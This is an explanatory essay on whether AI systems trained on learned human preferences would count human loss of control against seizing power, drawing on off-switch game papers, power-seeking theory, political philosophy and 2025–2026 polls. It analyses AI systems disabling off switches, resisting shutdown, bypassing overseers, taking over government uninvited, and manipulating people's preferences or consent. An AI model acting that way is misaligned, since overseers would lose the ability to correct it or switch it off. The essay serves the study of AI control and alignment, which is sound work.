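# Would preferences learned from people count against AI power and human loss of control?

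## What it would take for learned preferences to count against AI power

Preference learning is a set of methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour, their comparisons between options, or what they say. AI developers use it because nobody can write down in full what a capable AI system ought to aim at. They collect evidence of what people like, fit a numerical score to it (called a reward or utility), and train the system to reach outcomes that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this approach but describes it as dominant in both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values.

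Staying in charge may be one of the things people want. A resident might object to an AI system running her town because she expects it to do the job badly. That objection is instrumental, and it disappears once she, or an AI reasoning on her behalf, is convinced that the results would be good. Her objection is intrinsic if she would object however well the system did the job. Either way, she has an aversion to lost control, meaning that she thinks it is bad when people lose the ability to steer their own lives or their shared institutions, or when an AI system holds power over them. A system that learned this preference would have some reason not to take control, even where control would help it deliver other things she wants. Whether it would learn the preference depends partly on the evidence it gets.

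### The evidence a learner works from

Economists have long inferred wants from behaviour. They speak of revealed preference, meaning what people's choices imply they want, given some assumptions about their beliefs and mistakes. Since people do make mistakes, a learner cannot assume that they always pick what is best for them. The usual way round this is a noisy-choice model that researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

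P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, U(c) is the utility they expect from it, exp is the exponential function, and the sum Σ runs over every option c′ they could have picked, including c. β (beta) measures how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they get closer to always choosing the best one. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time.

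The model describes some real choices well. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) reports an experiment in which 30 subjects solved puzzles under time limits. The model fitted their choices with little error, and β rose as they got longer to think. A hurried choice is therefore weaker evidence of what someone wants than a considered one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats the model as standard, but objects that a fixed β lumps people's systematic biases in with random noise. That is a problem when a learner has to classify a wish for control as a value or an error.

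To get from choices back to values, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r)·P(r)

In this formula, r is one hypothesis about what the person values, P(r) is the probability the learner gave that hypothesis beforehand, and P(c | r) comes from the noisy-choice model, with r supplying the utilities. P(r | c) is the updated probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a woman turns down an automated adviser and gives up one unit of payoff to decide for herself. On one hypothesis, she values deciding at two units and gains one overall. On the other, she places no value on deciding and loses one. From this single choice, a learner that began at even odds gives the first hypothesis a probability of 73% if it assumes β = 1, and 95% if it assumes β = 3. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues,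 2022) proves that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes too high a β can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how much someone values deciding because of one mistaken choice.

Comparisons are the staple of chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a preference model, a network that scores responses so as to reproduce those picks, and train the chatbot towards high scores. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

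P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers A, while r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, this is the noisy-choice model again with only two options. (β has dropped out because one can fold it into the scale of the scores.)

The probability depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B), so anything the two responses have in common cancels. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. When a person compares a route over the rug with a route around it, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the destination, because both routes end in the same place. Two chatbot answers to a question about soup leave the AI with the same amount of power, so even a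 million such comparisons would carry no direct evidence about control. The preference model would have to judge questions about control by generalising from other topics.

What people say they want, in a survey, an interview or an instruction, is a stated preference. Jeon and colleagues treat speech as one more choice, in which the speaker picks one sentence out of all those available:

P(λ) = exp(β·E[r | λ]) / Σ exp(β·E[r | λ′])

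Here λ (lambda) is what the person said, and λ′ is each thing they could have said, including λ. E[r | λ] is the average score, under hypothesis r, of all the outcomes consistent with the sentence, and β is again the person's reliability. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, and a learner can infer this by considering the other sentences the person could have used.

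Jeon and colleagues wrote the formula for instructions to robots. It also fits survey answers if λ is the box a respondent ticks and λ′ is any box on the form, though this adds the assumption that respondents tick the box whose consequences they would like best. The formula also suggests why a learner may infer little from broad statements. "Humans should stay in control of AI" is consistent with a very wide range of worlds, good and bad, and the average over all of them may hardly differ from the average for the opposite answer.

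A learner with several sources multiplies their probabilities together, each with its own β, assuming the sources are independent once the person's values are known. If people tell a pollster they want to stay in control but then hand their decisions to a machine, whether the learner infers that they value control will depend heavily on the β it assigns to questionnaires and the β it assigns to behaviour.

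These methods also have a more basic gap in how they interpret acts of control. Jeon and colleagues show how a robot can learn from a person who switches it off. It treats the act as a comparison between what it was about to do and standing still, and infers that its plan was bad. It does not infer from this comparison that the person values having the switch. To learn that, its set of possible scores r would have to include some that depend on who holds control as well as on where the robot goes. Otherwise, no amount of data could lead it to such a score.

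### Why an uncertain AI might favour power

AI power here means an AI system's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever people want. Such power is useful for most purposes. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as resources or staying switched on, serve many different ends. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave this idea a mathematical form. The paper models an agent that moves between states of the world, each with a reward, and then shuffles the rewards among the states. Under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many shuffles favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the action that keeps fewer. Shutdown tends to be a poor choice because the agent cannot then reach any other state.

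That result concerns an agent with a fixed goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, come closer to the case of an AI that is trying to serve people but does not yet know what they want. In their set-up, an assistant has a range of hypotheses about the true reward and must act before a person reveals it. They prove that the value of the assistant's behaviour splits into two parts. The first is the reward it collects before this correction, averaged over its hypotheses. The second is its power at the moment of correction, defined as how well it could do from then on, averaged over the same hypotheses. An assistant that has kept its options open can serve almost any goal it later turns out to have. They also warn that an agent that maximises its own power in an environment it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it.

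This sum can count against AI power itself only if some of the hypotheses assign low scores to states in which the assistant dominates people. If enough of them do, those states lose value overall. If none do, the calculation may still penalize particular harms done on the way to power, but it won't penalize the power itself.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in general, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals. He thinks the prediction of power-seeking is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is also where an aversion to humans losing control would matter most. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He objects to counting rearranged versions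 of an agent's goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and the existence of many rearrangements of his values that favour robbery doesn't make him likely to rob her. He also doesn't rob banks just because money is useful, since he cares about other things too.

Thorstad's objection is strong against any claim that a learner would favour power merely because most conceivable goals do. A learner weighs goals by the evidence rather than equally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But Thorstad's reply depends on the agent having the right competing values, as he does about old ladies and banks. Whether an AI that learns its values from people would have them depends on how much probability it would assign, given human data, to hypotheses on which its own power, or people's loss of control,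 is bad.

### AI power without disempowerment, and the reverse

Thorstad also complains that few versions of the argument from power-seeking include much detail about which notion of power they use. The notion matters for preference learning because an aversion to powerful machines and an aversion to human disempowerment are different preferences. Human disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to steer their own lives or their shared institutions, and it and AI power don't always occur together.

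An AI system can be powerful while people keep the final say, because they can switch it off. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building systems of roughly this sort by making human power itself the objective, without trying to learn anyone's actual goals. It measures a person's power by the range of outcomes they could bring about, so someone who can reach any of eight different goals with certainty has three bits of power (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In a simulated grid world, a robot that did not know which square the human wanted to reach learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock the door that blocked the human and step aside. The paper's analysis also shows how this approach might fail. A robot doing research for people could end up with more power than they have, since some of its findings might be intelligible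 only to the robot. A robot that judges its own assistance valuable enough may also disable its pause button, and people would then lose the ability to pause it even if it kept helping them.

People can also lose control without any powerful AI. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) imagines a world with thousands of narrow machine-learning systems, similar to those that now keep people on social media. The systems compete for human attention and resources, and people find them difficult or impossible to uproot. Each may be able to do little on its own, but humanity has still "effectively lost control of the future". Turner calls the story implausibly specific and offers it only as an illustration, but something similar could happen with automated courts, lenders and employers that nobody can overrule any longer.

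A few people might also use AI to dominate everybody else, and that AI may be perfectly obedient. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* argues that AI may help some groups bring about the future they want, which most other people may regard as a catastrophe. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that seizing power is a sign of worse values than one would otherwise expect, whether a human or an AI does it. An aversion that applied only to machines in charge would not count against people who use AI to seize power.

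### A simple model of the trade-off

One can put the question in a small formula that scores a course of action open to the AI:

U = B − w·L

U is the overall value of the action, B is its benefit to people in every respect other than control, L is the amount of control they lose, and w is the weight they put on each unit of that loss. Holding back has a value of zero. For any fixed w, a large enough B outweighs the loss of control, so a finite w can't represent a person for whom no benefit could make up for that loss.

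Suppose an action has B = 10 and L = 1, and people who have the aversion hold it at w = 25. If the learner were certain that people had the aversion, the action would score 10 − 25 = −15 and the learner would not take it. If it were certain that they had none, the action would score 10. If it gives the aversion a probability of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, which exceeds the benefit, so it does not act. At a probability of 0.3, the expected penalty is 7.5 and the action's expected value is 2.5, so it acts. The threshold is B/(w·L) = 0.4. An AI that maximises expected value would therefore take control from people while believing there is a 30% chance that they would mind very much.

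The example above assumes that the learner has no further evidence to wait for. If it could first find out whether the aversion was present, it would act only when the aversion was absent and would earn 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average instead of 2.5. For a similar reason, a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) that is unsure what a fairly rational person wants has an incentive to let that person switch it off.

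Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values about human disempowerment could go badly wrong. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent assigns far less disvalue to disempowerment than it should, so w is too small. In rapid swamping, the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs disempowerment, so B is too large. He doubts that training would produce errors this large, and points to the moral understanding that language models already display. The learner at 0.3 in the example makes neither error. Its B is accurate and its w is right for people who hold the aversion, but it is not sure enough that they do hold it.

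A penalty of the same form already exists in AI safety research. Turner's thesis develops attainable utility preservation, which subtracts from the task reward a multiple of how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. The designer picks the multiplier, whereas w has to be learned from people. The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities, so it addresses AI power directly but people's loss of control only indirectly.

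### Four conditions

For an aversion that people actually have to restrain an AI that learns from them, four things must hold.

People's objection to losing control must show up in the data. The probability in the example can rise only if people do or say things that would be less likely if they did not mind losing control. Comparisons between two answers that don't change who has control will not raise it, and neither will choices made by people who never noticed that the choice affected control.

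The learned dislike must cover people's loss of control. If people dislike conspicuous power in a machine, and the learner picks up that dislike, L will be large for a powerful AI that anyone can switch off and close to zero for automated institutions that have quietly taken control from everyone. The learner would then hold back in the less dangerous of the two situations.

People's preference against losing control must have enough weight, and the learner must be able to tell how much weight it has. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to quarantine travellers, and tries to infer how that person trades one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that the observer cannot infer the trade-off when the right decision is always obvious, as with a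 traveller whose negative test is certain to be correct, because people with very different priorities would decide alike. Uncertain cases reveal the trade-off, and the observer needs fewer decisions when more of them lie near the point where the person's answer would change. By analogy, though the paper does not prove this, the informative choices for U = B − w·L are those in which the benefit of giving up control, B, roughly equals the weighted loss, w·L. If people have only faced easy cases, where the machine was plainly trustworthy or plainly not, a learner could be certain that they care about control and still have little idea whether w is 5 or 500.

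Finally, the aversion must last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that preferences change over time and with context, and a learner that keeps updating will follow those changes. People may stop minding an arrangement because it has become familiar, or because they can no longer picture an alternative. If w fell from 25 to 9, the learner would take the action in the example even if it were certain of the aversion, because the penalty of 9 would be smaller than the benefit of 10. If a system gained control gradually, people's current preferences could count less and less against each further step.

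## The argument that a good learner would inherit the aversion

Some AI researchers expect that a system which learned human preferences accurately would leave people in charge, without needing a separate rule to that effect. Their reasoning runs in four steps:

1. People want to stay in control of their own lives and their shared institutions.
2. An accurate learner picks up this preference along with all the others.
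3. Plans in which the AI takes power over people therefore score badly.
4. An AI that chooses the highest-scoring plan leaves power with people.

If this is right, an AI that gets better at understanding people also gets safer.

### Christiano's and Russell's versions

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, for a system that also keeps people informed about what it is doing and helps them stay in effective control of their resources. He considers an agent that picks each action to suit the short-term preferences of its overseer, the person it works for, including the preference that it be corrigible. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to. Christiano stresses that the agent need not learn anything new about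 its goal from the button press.

Christiano also thinks the preference is easy to learn. A system doesn't need an accurate model of someone to predict that they want their robot to stop when they press the button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He imagines an agent that scores each possible action by how happy it predicts the overseer would say they are with it. If the agent is considering an action because it would thwart the overseer's attempts at correction, the overseer's objection is easy to predict, and a more capable agent should predict it more reliably. He sets aside the possibility that the agent's predictions fail in situations unlike those it trained on, but an AI's first real opportunity to take power would probably be such a situation.

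Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related case in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His article *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, Russell adds that people do not, in the long run, want machines to enfeeble them or take away their autonomy. A well-designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

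The parent in the shoelace example still decides when to step back, and the child remains under the parent's authority. A machine could likewise protect people's skills and independence while holding all the power. A learner might therefore acquire a preference against enfeebling people without acquiring one against ruling them.

### Why the reason for the objection matters

Suppose an AI could take over a country's government. The takeover would bring people 10 units of benefit, but they would lose 50 if the AI turned out to be mistaken or hostile. They think there is a 30% chance that it would, so their instrumental objection is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. They also object to being ruled by an AI even apart from that risk, which adds 2 units. Their objections total 17 units, more than the benefit of 10, so they would refuse.

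Now suppose that the AI has learned these values perfectly but puts the chance that it is mistaken or hostile at 1%. The instrumental objection shrinks to 0.5 and the total objection to 2.5, so the takeover comes out ahead by 7.5. The AI agrees with people about what matters but overrules them because it disagrees with them about a factual question, whether it is trustworthy. The intrinsic part of the aversion would have to exceed 9.5 to stop it.

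The AI may be wrong to be so confident. An AI with subtly bad values would probably also think well of them, so a careful system would estimate how often systems that reach this conclusion turn out to be right. In the example, a chance of error above 16% would stop it. But an AI could come to have good evidence that it is reliable, and doubt would then no longer stop it.

Christiano's agent avoids part of this problem. It acts on the overseer's present preference whatever the reason for it, so an objection based on fear counts as much as one based on principle. An agent that pursues people's long-term interests looks for the reason behind an objection and disregards the objection if it thinks the reason is false. Christiano warns that if an agent accepts correction only as a means to long-term values it shares with the overseer, a slight divergence in those values "would turn the agent and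 the overseer into adversaries". But his own approach relies on the overseer's judgement of each act, and an overseer who can't tell whether they are still in control could approve a long series of acts that together remove their control.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* models an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the human knows it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. The game then has two moves:

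1. The robot either carries out the plan without asking (disabling its off switch if need be), proposes the plan and waits, or switches itself off, which is worth 0.
2. If the robot has waited, the human either lets the plan go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, she will stop the plan whenever it is bad, so waiting is worth 8. The paper proves that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

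But people make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 8p − 4(1 − p), which exceeds 4 only when p is above two thirds. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over the next best option has a compact form:

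Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here μ is the mean of the robot's belief and σ² is its variance. π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead, π′ is the slope of that function, and E averages the slope over the robot's belief. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision follows the plan's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overrode it at random. The robot waits when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot belief and any pattern of human error.

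The robot defers to the human only because it believes she knows something it doesn't. Her wish for control plays no part, so a plan that the robot carries out behind her back is worth exactly as much as the same plan with her approval. The original paper mentions a cost for disabling the switch as a possible complication, but leaves it for future work.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this kind of deference will not last. If the AI defers because people know more than it does about what they want, it would do better to learn what they know than to obey them. It can watch people, read what they have written and question them until further observation would no longer change its mind. After that it has no reason to defer. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference.

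In the earlier example, suppose the robot studies the human until it is 99% sure that the plan is good. Acting without asking is now worth 9.7, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9. For the robot to wait, the human must now be right more than 98% of the time, up from two thirds. If the robot becomes certain, she must never err. An AI that foresees this may have a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned much, because staying on would let it finish learning and then act.

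*The Off-Switch Game* partly concedes this argument. In its model, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch, and the paper notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. Russell also grants that when an agent can't reduce its uncertainty about the objective any further, it can replace the possible objectives with their average and act on that. His machines stay attentive to people because more evidence may come, and Yudkowsky worries about what they would do once the useful evidence has run out. Designers can't solve this by making the AI think it can learn nothing from human behaviour, because it would then have no reason to defer to people.

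*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI may bypass even a human who never makes a mistake, if each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code for deleting them suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for a payoff of -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of -5. If the AI always asks first, their best average payoff is 1, but they average 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

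They also prove that when the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the AI knows, the AI loses nothing by never asking. This comes close to a formal version of Yudkowsky's endpoint. More hopefully, they show that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss. Communicating everything may be hard for an AI that has more evidence than anyone could take in.

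One problem with letting an AI stop deferring once it has finished learning what people want is that its conclusions may still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. Such an AI might listen to people carefully, but nothing they told it about colours would make it doubt that it should be making paperclips.

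People might also mind being bypassed by an AI that was right. We can represent this in the off-switch game by subtracting a penalty k from the robot's payoff whenever it bypasses the human. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, and the human lets good plans through 90% of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting alone is worth 10 − k, so the robot waits whenever k is greater than 1. Further learning doesn't remove this reason to wait if people have the preference, because a robot that studies them becomes more certain of it. If they don't have it, the robot learns that too, and the problem of fully updated deference remains. An AI that trusts itself and has nothing left to learn would therefore hold back only if people have an intrinsic aversion to losing control.

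### Whether one can reasonably object to a good master

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if they never use it. He gives the example of a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order. The slave still lives as he pleases only because the master allows it, and has reason to stay in the master's favour. Pettit calls this domination. An AI that could overrule people whenever it chose, but never did, would be in much the same position as the master. More evidence of the AI's kindness would not answer Pettit's objection, because he objects to the power itself.

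John Stuart Mill argues differently in *On Liberty* (1859). He claims that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not best in itself, and that people develop judgement and character by making choices. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) applies this to politics and warns that even a very able despot would leave the people passive. Much of this argument is instrumental, because it concerns the effect on people's abilities. An AI could answer it by leaving people plenty to decide, as Russell's machine leaves them to tie their own shoelaces. Mill's claim about a life being one's own is harder to answer, but it applies better to choosing a career or a spouse than to deciding who runs the electricity grid.

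Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) treats autonomy as part of what makes a life go well, at least in modern societies. An autonomous person partly shapes her own life. On this account, an AI that measured people's welfare only by their health and contentment would leave out part of it.

The opposing view is that autonomy matters only insofar as it promotes welfare, meaning something like happiness or success in one's aims. On this view, there is no reason to insist on choosing for oneself when somebody else would choose better. Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends laws that override people's choices where those choices would defeat their own goals. People who hold this view can also explain why the kindly master bothers us. Real masters could turn cruel, or die and leave their slaves to someone worse, so readers may be reacting to a danger that the story rules out.

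That explanation has some force, but it doesn't obviously cover every case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin suggests that if machines turned out to be conscious, designers might make them extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell answers that this doesn't seem right either, because we wouldn't want people to be given happy drugs so that they enjoyed serving forever without freedom. He describes the servants as happy, so their future suffering can't be what bothers him. Many readers feel a similar unease about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies any experience one likes.

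A preference learner needs to know whether people would still object once they were sure of a good outcome, not which of these philosophers is right. Pettit and Raz show that a person can hold such an attitude consistently and after much thought, but not how common or strong it is. Better evidence on that comes from experiments that measure control premiums, the payoff people give up to keep a decision for themselves.

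### Whether human data would favour the aversion

Without human data, there would be little reason to expect an AI to have the aversion. Tarsney doubts that power alone predicts much about an agent, partly because different goals call for different kinds of power. For example, an agent content with most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few good ones.

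Tarsney's analysis treats power only as a means. He notes that an agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, which would stop it from doing so if strong enough. But he thinks it natural to assume that, when we know nothing about the agent's preferences, intrinsic aversion and intrinsic attraction are equally likely. The agent may then still be more likely to seek power than not. Suppose power is worth 3 to it as a means, and its intrinsic attitude is equally likely to add −10, −1, 1 or 10. The totals are −7, 2, 4 and 13, so the agent seeks power in three cases out of four.

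Learning from people should break this symmetry, because it gives us evidence about what an AI will value. Tarsney allows that real AI systems might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. It is less certain that learning from people would produce such values, because people dislike being ruled but many like ruling. An AI that adopts human attitudes as its own may turn a person's "I want to be in charge" into a wish to be in charge itself. If it instead treats those words as evidence about what the speaker wants, it learns to leave the speaker in charge. Russell proposes machines that learn only in this second way and have no interests of their own. Today's chatbots learn to imitate a great deal of human writing before developers train them on people's ratings, so they could pick up some desire to be in charge and some desire to leave people in charge.

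Even an AI that only serves people would learn from an ambitious politician that he wants power over everyone else. It would learn an aversion to human disempowerment from the data only if it gave more weight to the many people who would lose control than to the few who hope to gain it.

### An AI that governs well and that nobody asked to govern

Suppose an AI could run a country better than its present government does. It would settle court cases faster, prevent more illness and waste less money. Nobody has asked it to govern. It predicts that people would vote against the idea today, but that within five years nearly all of them would be glad it had taken over.

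The robot in the original off-switch game would go ahead. It has already predicted the vote and considers the result a mistake, so asking would only deprive people of the benefits. Christiano's agent would hold back, because people would object now if they knew what it was about to do. Russell's machine might do either, depending on whether people's long-run wish for autonomy covers their institutions as well as their own skills, and on how much they care about that autonomy compared with shorter hospital queues.

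Whether the aversion counts also depends on how the machine measures control. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the outcomes it could bring about, given how everyone else is disposed to behave. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings he suggested, so by this definition each has absolute power over the pizza. Suppose the governing AI is just as obliging and adopts any policy that people ask for. By the same definition, people would have lost no control over policy, and L in the formula U = B − w·L would be zero. The aversion would then have no effect, whatever its weight. Pettit would reply that this is the kindly master again, since people get their way only for as long as the AI is willing. To register the loss, the learner would have to check whether people could remove the AI if it stopped being so obliging.

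An AI that did count people's loss of control against taking power might still find a way to govern. If people object only to an AI taking power without their consent, it could get their consent first, and an AI that understands people well might be good at persuading them. Russell lists a similar open problem for his approach. Because human preferences can change, designers would have to make sure that an AI has no incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy.

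## What people say in surveys about human control over AI

In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults what the government's priorities on AI should be. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, while only about half thought promoting innovation was that important.

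For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 whether they agreed with more specific statements. Of these voters, 86% agreed and 6% disagreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Another 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, but support for the off switch was lower among voters under 35, at 74%.

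People are also wary of AI making decisions about individuals. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026 by researchers led by a team at Rutgers University. Fewer than one in ten would leave an AI unsupervised to decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring while a human made the final decision, and 26% would allow this for parole. Those who refused such help must have objected to something besides AI having the final say, or suspected that the human would approve whatever the AI recommended.

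From 29 September to 5 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI that doesn't exist yet. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. 66% of respondents rated AI becoming impossible to control as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, 66% said the same of human extinction, and 65% said the same of AI replacing human decision-making. The survey asked only whether each was a good reason, so extinction and the replacement of human decision-making could get similar scores even though few people can think they are equally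 bad.

### Giving political power to an algorithm

In some surveys outside the United States, the public appears much more willing to hand over control. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that 51% of Europeans supported the idea. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that support reached 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but that 69% of people in the UK and 54% in Germany were opposed. NBC Washington reports that about 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were opposed. The national figures are only rough because the survey averaged about 250 people per country.

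One of IE's researchers attributed the result to discontent with politicians. A voter who feels she has no influence over parliament may think she has little control to lose. She may also assume that the remaining human members could still overrule the algorithm, since the question was about only some of the seats. A system that learned from her support would then learn more about her opinion of parliament than about whether she minds an AI ruling her.

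IE University had asked a different question two years earlier. Its *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, which covers eight countries, reports that only a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. The questions differ too much for the two results to show a trend. India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*, a copy of IE's press release for its 2024 survey, reports that 79% supported AI in public services such as traffic management, but that Europeans opposed it for parole decisions. Among those aged 18 to 34, 34% would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf.

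The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of international discussions, asked participants whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Nearly 38% of 1,052 people in 68 countries thought so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The project reported 36.6% in a later round with 1,103 people in 69 countries. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58% agreed with a similar statement about local representatives. The word "local" might explain part of the gap, but the lower figures are safer to use because two separate rounds produced similar results.

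People can believe that AI would make better decisions and still not want it to decide. Participants in the later round strongly preferred AI that helped them understand issues and make their own informed choices. In the earlier formula, U = B − w·L, the question about representatives measures what people think of B, the benefit of letting AI decide. It doesn't measure what they think of L, the control they would lose, or how much they would mind losing it (w).

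### How control ranks among other worries

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reports evidence that losing control of AI isn't people's main concern. Its pollster asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. The foundation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) gives no percentages for this question, but it says voters worry most about whether they can trust and rely on the models, and then about job displacement.

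This answer is compatible with the Associated Press-NORC poll, which let people call both human control and workers' jobs extremely important. The foundation's question made respondents choose, so it is better evidence of priorities. But worry depends on how likely something is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance of an economic disruption, which would be a loss of 60 units to her, and a 2% chance that people lose control of AI, which would be a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 30 and 20, so she worries more about the economy even though she thinks losing control would be far worse. A learner that took her answer as a direct measure of w would set w much too low.

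In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. describes a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, in which 403 people in the US rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation came first, scams second and authoritarian use of AI third. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, behind job losses and the concentration of power in a few hands, and superintelligence came thirteenth. Many concerns with adjacent ranks were rated too similarly to separate reliably, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, which include both ceding control and superintelligence.

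### Agreement that costs nothing

The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with each of its three statements about control. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The institute could have checked for this by giving half its sample an opposite statement, such as one that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they control it. One of the three statements, which 84% of respondents agreed with, also combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure that the risk is addressed. A respondent who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no obvious answer to choose.

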